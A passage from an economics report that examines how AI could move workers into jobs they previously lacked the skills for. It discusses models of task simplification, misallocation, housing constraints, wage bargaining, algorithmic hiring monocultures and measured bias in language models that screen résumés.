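AI can open jobs to people who lack the skills for them by reducing the skill their tasks require. This is called simplification, and it most helps the people who were furthest from qualifying. Augmentation speeds up everyone at a task by the same percentage, so it hardly changes who is relatively good at what. Automation takes over some tasks and leaves workers more time for the others.

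Nobody has measured what AI does to each of the 19,530 tasks in the model, so Althoff and Reichardt asked language models to rate them. In their moderate scenario, AI saves about a quarter of the time an average task takes and can do 22 per cent of tasks alone. Average wages rise by 27.6 per cent in the long run (the estimate was 24 per cent in the paper's November 2025 version). The ratio between a high wage (the 90th percentile) and a low one (the 10th) falls by 24 per cent. Simplification accounts for this whole fall in inequality, since the ratio would rise slightly without it.

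The ratings are the weakest part of the estimate. The rated time saving in coding is about 30 per cent, while the trials that Althoff and Reichardt list range from a 56 per cent saving to a 19 per cent increase in time taken among experienced developers. All of these trials tested older AI systems, so a rating that looks too high for those systems may be too low for current ones.

Job advertisements offer some evidence that AI is simplifying jobs. Since 2022, their wording has become less specialised in the occupations where Althoff and Reichardt expect the most simplification. Before then, wording in these occupations had followed the same trend as in others. Employers may now need less expertise, but they may also be writing advertisements with AI, which produced more generic posts in the experiment by Wiles and Horton. If employers in these occupations use AI to write advertisements more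 than others do, the wording would change even if the jobs did not.

### How much of the gain comes from people changing jobs

Althoff and Reichardt don't report how much of the 27.6 per cent comes from people moving. To find out, they would have to rerun the model with the same AI but everyone kept in their old occupation, and compare the two results.

In their results, augmentation alone raises average wages by 22 per cent and automation alone by 8 per cent, while simplification alone lowers them by 3 per cent. Together, these separate effects multiply to a gain of 27.8 per cent (1.22 × 1.08 × 0.97), almost the full result, so the channels hardly reinforce one another. Simplification, which does the most to let people into jobs they couldn't do before, therefore does not raise the average wage.

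The moves could still have value, because the 3 per cent loss is the net result of gains from easier tasks and better jobs and a larger loss from lower skill. In the model, people learn by doing tasks that are somewhat too hard for them, so they learn less from simpler ones. Average verbal skill falls from 3.58 to 3.34 points and technical skill from 3.40 to 3.23. The gain from moving could be several per cent of wages or close to zero.

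Some of the movement only preserves a gain from automation, as when a clerk becomes a builder because AI has taken over office tasks. In the model, changing occupation is as bad for a worker as losing 29 per cent of a year's pay. The model has no unemployment, so a displaced clerk always has a job.

The average wage gain depends heavily on how much effort it takes to use AI well. When Althoff and Reichardt assume that adopting AI reduces a worker's output by between 22 and 28 per cent, with the largest loss for those who learn slowly, the average gain falls from 27.6 to 0.3 per cent. Inequality still falls by 15 per cent. They estimated the loss from surveys of AI use in 2024 and treat it as permanent, so 0.3 per cent is probably too low.

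### When easier work lowers the reward for skill

If more people can do a job, those who could already do it face more competition. In the model, employment grows most in architecture, engineering and the sciences, and average pay falls most there. Part of the fall occurs because less skilled newcomers lower the average. But wages at the very top of the distribution hardly rise, while Althoff and Reichardt found gains of over 40 per cent for the bottom half in their earlier version.

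If engineers earn less because newcomers have made engineering cheaper, their customers gain what the engineers lose, and the country also has more engineering. Output could fall later if people stop acquiring skills that no longer pay. Althoff and Reichardt include learning on the job but not the choice of what to study, so they may underestimate this loss. They calculate that degrees in law, philosophy and political science become less valuable relative to engineering and mechanics, and students could respond by avoiding them.

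AI can also make a job harder to enter. Suppose a job consists of an easy task that needs skill 2 and a hard one that needs skill 5. If AI lowers the skill needed for the hard task to 4, more people can do the job. If it takes over the easy task instead, only the hard one is left and fewer people qualify. UC San Diego's *Is AI Killing the Early Career Job Market* (2025) summarises David Autor and Neil Thompson's research on this second effect, in which fewer workers can do what remains and those who can may earn more. Althoff and Reichardt allow for this effect and find that it matters little for AI overall, though it could matter a great deal in a particular job.

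### Who works with whom

Firms can use people with less knowledge by giving them easier tasks or by giving them someone to ask for help. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) study firms of the second kind, in which less knowledgeable people, called workers, take on projects and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, called solvers.

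Suppose a worker can solve 60 per cent of the problems she meets, a solver can solve 90 per cent, and answering a question takes half as long as doing a project. Each worker asks a question on 40 per cent of projects, so one solver has time for five workers. In the time one project takes, the six of them complete an average of 4.5 projects, compared with 3.9 if each worked alone. They complete more because the solver spends his time only on problems the workers can't solve, and his knowledge applies to five people's work instead of only his own.

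Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that can do whatever a person with a given amount of knowledge can do, as workers or solvers. The effect depends on whether the AI knows about as much as a human worker (basic AI) or as much as a human solver (advanced AI). The table gives the wages that follow from their equations if people's knowledge is spread evenly from none to complete. A wage of 1 equals the value of one completed project. Basic AI solves 42.5 per cent of problems and advanced AI solves 85 per cent.

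| Problems the person can solve | Before AI | With basic AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40, worker | 0.30, worker | 0.47, worker with an AI solver |
| 60% | 0.69, worker | 0.68, solver | 0.70, worker |
| 80% | 0.89, solver | 1.30, solver for AI workers | 0.82, worker |
| 100% | 1.58, solver | 2.00, solver for AI workers | 2.00, solver for AI workers |

Basic AI opens better work to people with middling skills and hurts the least skilled. Someone who can solve 60 per cent of problems becomes a solver, helping others with problems they can't solve, although she earns no more for it. The best solvers move to supervising AI, so someone who can solve 10 per cent of problems now gets help from a person who can solve 58 per cent, down from 81 per cent.

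Advanced AI reverses these moves. The weakest worker gets an AI solver and earns more, while someone who can solve 80 per cent of problems goes back to routine work. Workers promoted because of one generation of AI could therefore lose that promotion when the next one arrives.

The result also depends on whether the AI can work alone. If it could only give advice, it wouldn't compete with the least knowledgeable workers for projects, and its advice would be cheap because nobody could use the AI for anything else. If advice from the advanced AI cost nothing, the person who can solve 10 per cent of problems would earn at least 0.85 instead of 0.47. Ide and Talamàs find that the least knowledgeable people gain most from AI that only advises and the most knowledgeable gain most from AI that works alone, but total output is higher when AI can work alone. A government that restricted AI agents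 to advising would therefore open more jobs to less skilled people but reduce total output.

The evidence for these shifts is anecdotal. In a 2022 survey of lawyers who handle mergers, AI had taken over document review and junior lawyers had moved on to analysis and client work. In investment banks, junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI did work that used to involve the analysts. The model also assumes there are always more projects than people and machines can take on. If computing power became so plentiful that projects ran out, everyone who knew less than the AI would lose their job.

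### Strengths that a test of individuals would miss

Ranking people by how many problems they can solve leaves out how they make up for one another's weaknesses. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores the reverse, and a coordinator scores 1 at both but makes it easier for others to work together.

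A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in coding and writing. A coder alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. Working in firms with writers raises a coder's wage from 1.49 to 4.13, with no change in her coding ability.

The coordinators would score lowest on any test of individual skill. They would earn 0.70 working alone, but they earn 2.41 in a firm. Adding one to a team of six raises its output from 82.7 to 91, and the extra output is worth about 2.5 at the market price. An employer who used AI to score applicants individually would reject them.

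AI that makes up for people's weaknesses would reduce what they gain from working together. If a tool raised everyone's weaker skill from 1 to 3, a coder working alone would have a competence of 4.5 and a mixed team would have 6. Joining a mixed team would then raise the coder's competence by a third, instead of nearly tripling it as it did without the tool. She could do more jobs by herself, and finding the right colleagues would matter less.

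The value of coordinators depends on whether AI agents learn to work together better than people do. Imas and colleagues describe current AI teams as poor at this, making errors and losing information at each handover. If agents overcame these problems, large firms made up mostly of AI could push out human firms, and people would lose jobs suddenly. As long as they don't, teams of people with complementary skills can outperform an AI that is better than the average person at everything.

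### Early jobs that teach the skills for later ones

People also qualify for demanding jobs by doing easier ones first. According to a survey described in WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*, most workers think that routine junior tasks help build the skills for advanced work. If AI does those tasks, it may make it harder for people to qualify for the jobs it was supposed to open to them.

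Employers have little reason to prevent this. Suppose a junior analyst costs a firm $50,000 a year, software can do the same work for $30,000, and a year's experience adds $40,000 to what the analyst will produce later. The country is $20,000 better off if the firm employs her than if it buys the software. But if she is likely to take her experience to another employer, the firm does better to buy the software and save $20,000. She could solve the problem by working for $30,000, if she could live on that and knew what the experience was worth.

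Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, reaches the same conclusion with a full model. Markets automate early-career tasks more than is good for society, because people learn much of what they need at work from practice and experienced colleagues. Better automation of these tasks raises output at first but leaves later generations with less knowledge.

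It is less clear that this is already happening. Young workers have lost ground in jobs where AI can do many of the junior tasks, but Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, consider it premature to blame AI. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings and point out that working from home also spread after the pandemic in the occupations most exposed to AI. Beginners are harder to train when nobody is in the office, so firms might have hired fewer of them even without AI.

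### Teaching people with AI

AI could also teach people the skills a job requires. In a trial published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The difference, between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations, is very large for an educational experiment. But the trial covered only two lessons at a highly selective university, and the students took the tests right after each lesson.

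A World Bank trial in Nigeria lasted longer and found a smaller effect. Secondary-school students who attended six weeks of after-school sessions with an AI tutor and a teacher scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than a comparison group that had no extra sessions. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the additional teaching rather than the AI.

Other students have learned less with AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey one of two chatbots, or none, while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those with none, but 17 per cent lower in an exam without it, probably because they had been asking it for answers. Students whose chatbot gave hints written with teachers' help scored 127 per cent higher in practice, but no better in the exam than those who had used no AI.

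Adults may have the same problem at work. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar tool averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about it, while those who worked without AI averaged 67 per cent. Althoff and Reichardt cite this experiment to support their assumptions about learning.

These trials measured test scores over hours or weeks, and none followed adults into a new occupation. An accountant who wants to become a nurse needs years of study, practice with patients and a licence. AI tutoring could shorten the study, but she would still need a place on a nursing course and an income while she trained. A programmer learning a new programming language could benefit much sooner, since he can practise alone and show an employer the result.

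## Which assumptions about prices, skills and preferences drive the estimates?

Estimates of how much a country could gain by moving people into better-suited work depend on assumptions about things economists can't observe directly. These include how far a job's pay would fall if more people entered it, how much one person's talents vary between jobs, and how many people choose a job because they like it.

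### Why only large wedges leave much to gain

Moving people adds almost nothing when everyone is already close to the right job. Suppose an extra lawyer adds 1 per cent more to output than an extra teacher. A few teachers could move into law before the gap closed, and each would add less than 1 per cent more than before. If the gap were 10 per cent, about ten times as many could move and each would add about ten times as much extra output, so the total gain, which grows with the square of the gap, would be about a hundred times larger.

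Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, give a formula for a simple economy in which every producer uses labour and sells directly to consumers:

gain from removing the wedges ≈ ½ × σ × variance of the log wedges

σ is the elasticity of substitution between the producers' goods, and producers with larger sales get more weight in the variance. If σ is 3, wedges with a standard deviation of 10 per cent reduce output by 1.5 per cent, and a standard deviation of 30 per cent reduces it by 13.5 per cent.

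Because the formula uses the variance of wedges, a wedge that is the same everywhere adds nothing to the estimated loss. If every employer underpaid women by 20 per cent, the underpayment would give no woman a reason to switch from law to teaching, though it might lead some to train less or stay at home.

A simplified version of the model by Hsieh and colleagues gives a similar formula for the output lost when barriers divert women from the occupations that suit them:

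loss in women's output ≈ ½ × (θ − 1) ÷ (1 − η) × variance of the log barriers

θ is higher when a person's talents differ less between occupations, and η measures how much skill people gain by spending more on training. At the values Hsieh and colleagues use, the loss is about 0.56 times the variance. For white women, the variance fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 between 1960 and 2010. If it fell by the same amount for all women, who are half the population, GDP would rise by about 8 per cent.

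The estimated gain rises roughly with the square of the barriers, which also magnifies any error in measuring them. If the barriers that remained in 2010 were a quarter smaller (in logs) than Hsieh and colleagues estimated, removing them would raise GDP by about 5.6 per cent instead of 9.9 per cent.

### Separating technology from allocation

Hulten's theorem can ignore reallocation because it assumes there are no wedges. Under that assumption, people who change jobs in response to a new technology add almost nothing by moving. When there are wedges, these moves matter, and Baqaee and Farhi split productivity growth into two parts. The technology part is the growth that would occur if every producer kept its old share of the economy's labour and materials. The change in allocative efficiency is the growth that comes from shifts in those shares.

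Suppose a country spends equal amounts on law and teaching. Law firms charge 50 per cent more than their costs, while schools charge only their costs. People then buy too little legal work, and an extra lawyer adds 50 per cent more to output than an extra teacher. If AI makes every lawyer 1 per cent more productive, output rises by 0.5 per cent before anyone changes jobs. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between legal work and teaching, is 3, cheaper legal work also attracts enough clients to draw people out of teaching, and the total gain is 0.7 per cent. If AI makes teachers 1 per cent more productive instead, with σ still at 3, people leave law and output rises by only 0.3 per cent. If σ is 1, nobody moves, and the gain is 0.5 per cent in both cases.

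Baqaee and Farhi applied the split to American firms and attributed about half of TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 to better allocation. Sales had shifted towards firms with high markups (prices far above cost), which had been producing too little. But markups also became more unequal, so output fell further below what the best possible allocation would have produced.

Baqaee and Farhi estimate that eliminating markups would raise TFP by about 15 per cent, compared with Arnold Harberger's 1954 estimate of 0.1 per cent. Harberger had data only for whole industries, and markups differ more between firms in one industry than between industries. Customers also switch between firms more readily than between industries, so the relevant elasticity of substitution (σ) is higher. Allowing for firms that buy from one another almost triples the estimated loss. Baqaee and Farhi used data on listed companies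 and had to fill in many gaps, so they advise caution about the exact numbers.

Markups apply to products rather than people, but estimates of misallocated talent also depend on how finely the data are divided. Hsieh and colleagues use broad occupational categories, so they can't identify a family doctor who would have been a gifted surgeon.

### Testing the estimate for the United States

Hsieh and colleagues checked their main result by changing one assumption at a time. The table shows how much of the growth in market GDP per person between 1960 and 2010 they attribute to falling barriers in each case.

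| Assumption | Share of growth |
|---|---|
| Main result (σ = 3, θ = 2, η = 0.103, everyone chooses by talent) | 41.5% |
| Occupations are hard to substitute (σ = 1.05) | 22.2% |
| Occupations are easy to substitute (σ = 10) | 42.9% |
| A person's talents differ more between occupations (θ = 1.5) | 45.3% |
| A person's talents differ less between occupations (θ = 4) | 32.2% |
| Spending on training adds less skill (η = 0.05) | 39.8% |
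| Spending on training adds more skill (η = 0.20) | 44.4% |
| 22 per cent of people choose by taste | 37.4% |
| Half of people choose by taste | 28.3% |
| Everyone chooses by taste | 5.6% |
| Women face no barriers in jobs that need physical strength | 38.7% |
| The groups have no pay gaps in any year | 33.5% |

In the last row, the estimate falls by only about a fifth when the pay gaps disappear, so it depends mainly on which jobs people hold.

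Hsieh and colleagues set σ at 3 but say that they have no information about its true value. When σ is 1.05, one kind of work can hardly replace another, so each woman who becomes a lawyer pushes down the price of legal work, and fewer women find it worthwhile to leave unpaid work at home. Falling barriers then explain 70 per cent of the rise in participation in paid work, instead of 90 per cent. But they still account for 33.5 per cent of growth in total output, including work at home, almost the same as in the main result. The choice of σ mostly affects how much of the gain appears in GDP.

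The value of θ is also uncertain. The spread of pay within occupations implies about 1.5, while men's response to changes in pay implies about 2.6, so Hsieh and colleagues chose 2 as a compromise. They also tried 4, because some of the spread in pay may come from people who would do well in any job.

### Why one version of the test gives 177 per cent

Results for different values of θ are fairly close because Hsieh and colleagues re-estimate the barriers for each value. If they keep the barriers estimated with θ = 2 and raise θ to 3, falling barriers account for 177 per cent of growth, which implies that output per person would have shrunk if the barriers had not fallen.

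The table uses the earlier example of law and teaching, in which a barrier of 2 leaves only 20 per cent of women in law, to illustrate the problem. It shows the losses at different values of θ, both when the barrier stays the same and when the researcher adjusts it so that the model still puts 20 per cent of women in law. The losses are the shortfall in women's average output compared with men's.

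| θ | Women in law if the barrier stays at 2 | Loss | Barrier that keeps 20% of women in law | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 5.1% | 2.00 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 11% | 8.3% | 1.59 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 9.6% | 1.41 | 3.7% |

When people are almost equally good at several jobs, a barrier diverts more of them into other work. A model with θ = 3 and a barrier of 2 therefore predicts that 11 per cent of women are lawyers, which contradicts the data. The researcher has to lower the barrier to 1.59 to match it, and the loss then changes little. A forecaster who put the published barriers into a model with a different θ would get a large but meaningless gain.

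### Talent or taste

The growth estimate falls most when the model assumes that people choose jobs by taste rather than talent. If everyone is equally able in every job, a woman who leaves teaching for law is no better suited to law than the person she replaces. Output rises only if she moves to a job where the same ability is worth more. Removing the barrier still makes her better off because she gets work she prefers. In the model, evening out the barriers raises wellbeing by the same amount whether people choose by talent or taste, but little of that gain appears in GDP if they choose by taste.

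Hsieh and colleagues used the careers of young white men to estimate how many people choose their occupation by taste rather than talent. If people choose by taste, average pay must rise in a growing occupation to attract people who like the work less. If they choose by talent, the newcomers are less able than the existing workers, which holds average pay down. Between 1960 and 2010, pay rose only slightly more in the occupations that grew. The simplest calculation implies that 8 per cent of people choose by taste.

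The preferred figure of 22 per cent allows for changes in how much people like each occupation, but assumes that these changes are unrelated to changes in the occupation's technology. That is doubtful, since a machine that makes a job more productive may also make it more pleasant. Even so, the share would have to be much higher than 22 per cent to overturn the result.

Changes in social norms complicate the comparison. It makes little difference to growth whether employers kept women out of medicine or women had learned not to want it. If everyone chooses an occupation by taste, falling barriers alone account for 5.6 per cent of growth, and adding changing group preferences raises the share to 19.8 per cent.

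The tests change one assumption at a time. If occupations were hard to substitute and half of people chose by taste, the share would presumably be lower than the 22.2 or 28.3 per cent that each change gives alone. The tests also concern past growth, so they don't show how much the estimate of 9.9 per cent still to be gained would change.

### When errors in the data look like misallocation

The variance formula counts any unexplained difference as a wedge, including errors in the data. If true wedges have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and data errors unrelated to them also have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the measured variance is twice the true variance and the estimated gain is twice the true gain.

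This problem affects an influential method that Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow used in 2009 to study factories. Plants in the same industry differ greatly in how much revenue they earn per unit of labour, capital and materials. Under the method's assumptions, these ratios would be equal if every input were in its best use, so the method uses the gaps to measure misallocation. But a plant may also have a high ratio because its records overstate its revenue or understate its inputs (Bils, Klenow and Ruane, 2020, *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*).

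Plant growth can help separate genuine differences in the ratio of revenue to inputs from measurement error. Suppose two plants each earn $100 million from $50 million of inputs, but one mistakenly reports $150 million of revenue, so its ratio appears to be 3 instead of 2. If both plants double in size and the error stays at $50 million, the accurate plant's reported revenue doubles, while the other's rises by only 67 per cent, to $250 million. If the high ratio were genuine, that plant's reported revenue would also have doubled. When revenue at plants with high ratios grows more slowly than their inputs, measurement error is probably part of the reason.

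Without the correction for measurement error, American manufacturing appeared to fall from three-fifths of its potential output in 1978 to a third in 2013, a decline that would have cut annual productivity growth by 1.7 percentage points. India appeared to produce about half of its potential. With the correction, the United States produced more than two-thirds of its potential, and the decline was modest. The correction reduced the estimated potential gains from reallocation by 60 per cent in the United States and 20 per cent in India. The true gains may be smaller still, because the method can't detect errors proportional to a plant's size.

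### Housing and the cost of moving

Some wedges persist because moving is expensive. Hsieh and Moretti (2019), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, studied 220 American metropolitan areas from 1964 to 2009, a period in which the spread of wages between cities doubled for comparable workers. In their model, people move until no other city would suit them better, judging each city by

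wage × amenities ÷ (housing price)^β

where β is the share of spending that goes on housing. If β is a third and housing costs 3.4 times as much in San Jose as in Cleveland, a 50 per cent pay rise leaves a programmer no better off for moving. She stays where she is, although she would produce more in San Jose. Hsieh and Moretti calculated that if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had relaxed their building restrictions to the level of the median city, American GDP in 2009 would have been 3.7 per cent higher.

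That figure has not held up well. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan found miscalculations, which Hsieh and Moretti acknowledged, according to Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*. Greaney (2026), in a comment also called *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, tried to replicate the result and found that relaxing the rules would lower output. He traced the discrepancy to errors in the code, and also found that the result depended on the unit in which the model counts people. After he removed that dependence, relaxing the rules raised output by a few hundredths of a per cent, about a hundredth of the original estimate.

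The unit used to count workers can matter, as in the equation for housing prices. A city's price equals a constant times L^γ, where L is the number of workers and γ is higher when building is harder. For a city of 5 million workers, cutting γ from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the price by 38 per cent if L is in millions, and by 92 per cent if L is in thousands.

In reply to an earlier version of the critique, Hsieh argued that general equilibrium effects make the unit irrelevant. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023) points out that this doesn't address the coding errors. Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney* makes a rough calculation, guessing that 5 per cent of Americans would move if building were easier. If each of them produced 20 per cent more, GDP would rise by 1 per cent, well above Greaney's figure. For GDP to rise by 3.7 per cent, each would have to produce 74 per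 cent more.

The estimates therefore depend heavily on how many people would move. In a second version of their model, Hsieh and Moretti let people differ in how attached they are to particular places, so fewer move for higher pay. Search costs have a similar effect in Bagger and Lentz's estimates for Denmark.

### What happens to a job's pay as people enter it

Suppose 100 equally able people work as lawyers or teachers, and a barrier keeps all but 20 of them out of law. Output in dollars is

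50,000 × (lawyers^(2/3) + teachers^(2/3))^(3/2)

which is the production function of Hsieh and colleagues for two occupations with σ = 3. Everyone earns what an extra person in their job would add. The table shows what happens as the barrier falls.

| Lawyers | Teachers | Lawyer's pay | Teacher's pay | Total output | Gain from the last ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | $93,800 | $59,100 | $6.60 million | – |
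| 30 | 70 | $83,100 | $62,600 | $6.87 million | $271,000 |
| 40 | 60 | $76,000 | $66,400 | $7.02 million | $149,000 |
| 50 | 50 | $70,700 | $70,700 | $7.07 million | $48,000 |

Each person who moves from teaching to law makes legal work more plentiful and teaching scarcer, so the next move adds less. The total gain from 30 moves is about $467,000, or 7 per cent. Multiplying the initial pay gap of $34,700 by 30 would overstate it at $1.04 million, or 16 per cent. The variance formula gives a close estimate of 6.5 per cent.

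If σ is 1.05 and the starting pay and numbers are the same, the gap closes after only nine people have moved, and output rises by 2.2 per cent. The gain would also shrink faster if people differed in talent and those best suited to law moved first.

A trial that moved a single teacher into law would measure a gain of nearly $34,700, but the average over all 30 moves is $15,600. Multiplying the result of a small trial by the number of people who might later use the tool would give an estimate more than twice the true gain.

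## Who would gain and who would lose?

In the example of lawyers and teachers, moving 30 teachers into law raises total output by about $467,000. The 20 existing lawyers lose $462,000 in total because their pay falls from $93,800 to $70,700 each. The 30 movers gain $348,000, and the 50 who stay in teaching gain $580,000 because teachers have become scarcer. The winners together gain about twice what the lawyers lose, so they could compensate the lawyers, but the market does not require it.

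### Whose earnings rose when barriers fell

Something similar happened in the United States between 1960 and 2010, when barriers to women and Black men fell. Hsieh and colleagues calculate how much of each group's earnings growth came from the falling barriers.

| | Share of earnings growth due to falling barriers | Share of the narrowing wage gap with white men due to falling barriers |
|---|---|---|
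| White women | 77% | 148% |
| Black women | 51% | 85% |
| Black men | 29% | 98% |
| White men | −12% | – |

The 148 per cent figure is a sign that the model overshoots. It predicts slower growth in white men's earnings than occurred, so it overstates how far women caught up.

Falling barriers lowered white men's wages by 11 per cent, but technology and schooling raised them by more, so their wages still rose over the period. Many of these men lived with a woman whose earnings had grown, so their families lost less than the men themselves did.

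With AI, the people most at risk are likewise those already in the jobs that others enter, such as engineers whose work AI has simplified. Some able workers may also lose out because employers can no longer recognise them, as in Galdin and Silbert's simulation of hiring without informative proposals. Barriers to entering professions in the United States fell over decades, largely as new generations chose different careers, but a tool that opened a profession within five years would cut the pay of people in mid-career, who can't easily switch to another.

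### Better sorting can widen pay gaps

Reallocation can also raise inequality when nobody new enters an occupation. In the earlier example of two workers and two firms, where output is the worker's skill times the firm's productivity, moving the strong worker to the strong firm raises total output from 22 to 26. If each worker earns what they produce, the strong worker's pay rises from 12 to 20 and the weak worker's falls from 10 to 6.

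Whether this makes people better off on average depends on how much a given sum is worth to each of them. Hsieh and colleagues assume that wellbeing depends on the logarithm of consumption, so a 10 per cent rise adds as much to a poor person's wellbeing as to a rich person's. On that measure, the strong worker's gain (from 12 to 20) and the weak worker's loss (from 10 to 6) cancel exactly, because 12 × 10 = 20 × 6, even though output is 18 per cent higher. If the strong worker gave 4 to the weak worker, they would have 16 and 10, and the weak worker would be no worse off than before.

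American pay records show a large shift in who works where. In *Firming Up Inequality* (2019), Jae Song and several co-authors found that about two-thirds of the rise in earnings inequality between 1978 and 2013 came from growing differences in average pay between firms, and a third from differences within them. Average pay diverged mainly because high-wage workers became more likely to work at high-wage firms and with one another. These two changes contributed about equally, while the premiums that firms paid to similar workers did not become much more unequal. The records cover pay, not output, so they don't show whether the extra sorting made the country richer.

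### Who keeps the gain from a better match

Better matching should raise pay by giving workers more offers to bargain with. But employers could use the same technology to learn the lowest wage each person would accept.

Suppose five people could each produce $26 an hour at a warehouse, and the lowest wages they would accept are $16, $18, $20, $22 and $24. An employer that must offer everyone the same wage makes the most profit by paying $20 and hiring three of them. The table compares this with an employer that knows what each person would accept, and with a market in which many warehouses can easily find the same five people.

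| | People hired | Output per hour | Employers' profit per hour | Workers' gain over the least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wage for everyone ($20) | 3 | $78 | $18 | $6 |
| Employer pays each the least they would accept | 5 | $130 | $30 | $0 |
| Many employers compete ($26) | 5 | $130 | $0 | $30 |

Better information raises output by the same amount in the last two rows, but the employer takes all the gain in one and the workers take it all in the other. A platform could use a person's past pay or the offers they have turned down to estimate the lowest pay they would accept. Freelancer.com already asks workers to name a price with every application. An AI agent working for the job-seeker could keep such information private and collect rival offers.

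The Economic Policy Institute, a pro-labour American think tank, argues that this balance of power matters more than the technology. Its 2024 report traces the disagreement to two models of the labour market. In the first, employers compete fully and supply and demand set each wage, so a large change in pay must come from something like new technology. In the second, changing jobs is hard, so employers can pay less than a worker's labour is worth, and unions, minimum wages and low unemployment can raise pay without reducing employment. The difficulties include researching vacancies, rearranging childcare and switching health insurance. Matching tools help only with researching vacancies.

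EPI's best historical evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity accelerated, yet wages grew healthily because unemployment was low. This shows that rapid technological change can coincide with broad wage growth, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that might do most of a worker's tasks.

EPI also gives an example relevant to matching. In the mid-2010s, many employers used software that automatically rejected applicants who had been out of work for six months. EPI opposed a proposed ban because there were too few jobs, so hiring one long-term unemployed person would have meant not hiring someone else. As total unemployment fell, long-term unemployment fell even faster. The argument is strong in a slump, but when jobs are plentiful, who gets which job affects output, and a careless filter can leave a suitable worker in the wrong job.

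Economists who model technology's effect on pay would reply that AI can change wages even if nobody's bargaining power changes. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, for example, simpler tasks narrow inequality and bargaining plays no role. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a less welcome effect, in which AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier.

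Suppose careful work always produces output worth $100, while careless work produces it 60 per cent of the time and otherwise produces nothing. For the worker, the effort of careful work is as bad as losing $30, and that of careless work as bad as losing $14. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays only for good output. If it pays $40, the worker gains $10 on average either way (40 − 30, or 0.6 × 40 − 14), so $40 is just enough to get careful work, and the employer keeps $60.

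If AI reduces the effort cost of careful work to $28 and of careless work to $4, the employer must pay $60 to get careful work, which leaves a profit of $40. A worker who would gain only $5 from another job would do careless work for $9, which leaves an average profit of $51. The employer therefore redesigns the job around careless work. Both are worse off, as the worker's gain falls from $10 to $5 and the employer's profit from $60 to $51. Employers may be unable to prevent this, since workers can use AI on their own.

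The result also supports part of EPI's case. If the worker could come out $20 ahead elsewhere, careless work would leave the employer only $36, and the careful, well-paid job would survive. Tools that help people find other offers could therefore protect good jobs. The result from Fahn and colleagues is theoretical, though, and depends on AI helping careless work more than careful work.

### When every employer uses the same model

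Hiring errors do less damage when employers make different ones, because an applicant misjudged by one firm can try another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when many employers buy screening software from the same company, using 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The supplier, pymetrics, had applicants play online games and trained a model for each job on how current employees played them. It stored each applicant's results and reused them for applications over the next 330 days.

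Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent received a "do not recommend" for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. When Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one. But people would have to send 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

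Repeated rejection may partly reflect real differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections looked independent. But those applicants were fictitious and differed only in details assigned at random, so the experiment included no weak applicants whom every firm would reject. Bommasani and colleagues also did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so they can't say which rejections were mistakes.

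*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether firms exclude more people when they share a hiring model. If three firms with one vacancy each rank five applicants identically, they hire the top three between them. Two people miss out, just as two would if the firms' rankings differed, though not necessarily the same two. This argument works when firms choose the best of the remaining applicants, but it is weaker for software like pymetrics's, which rejects anyone below a fixed score.

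The averages also concealed racial gaps in some positions. The pymetrics models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones. The ratio of these rates, 0.90, is above the four-fifths threshold below which American regulators may investigate. But in 11 per cent of positions the ratio for Black applicants was below four-fifths by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The average ratio for Black applicants was 0.94 in sales but 0.81 in computing and mathematics. Software that looks acceptable overall could therefore still divert Black applicants from computing into sales.

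### Bias in language models

Researchers usually test language models for bias by giving them identical résumés under different names. In 2025 Jiafu An and co-authors reported that models scoring about 361,000 résumés gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men, with differences large enough to change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on more than 24,000 paired postings each and found that the direction of the bias had changed. Older models favoured white candidates, and GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points. Models from 2024 onwards favoured Black candidates by 0.4 to 3 points or showed no racial gap, and favoured women or showed no gender gap. In the experiment with 83,000 applications, a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of hearing back from an employer by about 2 points. The models'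 gaps are roughly as large as those of human employers, but many now run in the opposite direction, so employers would still pass over equally suitable people.

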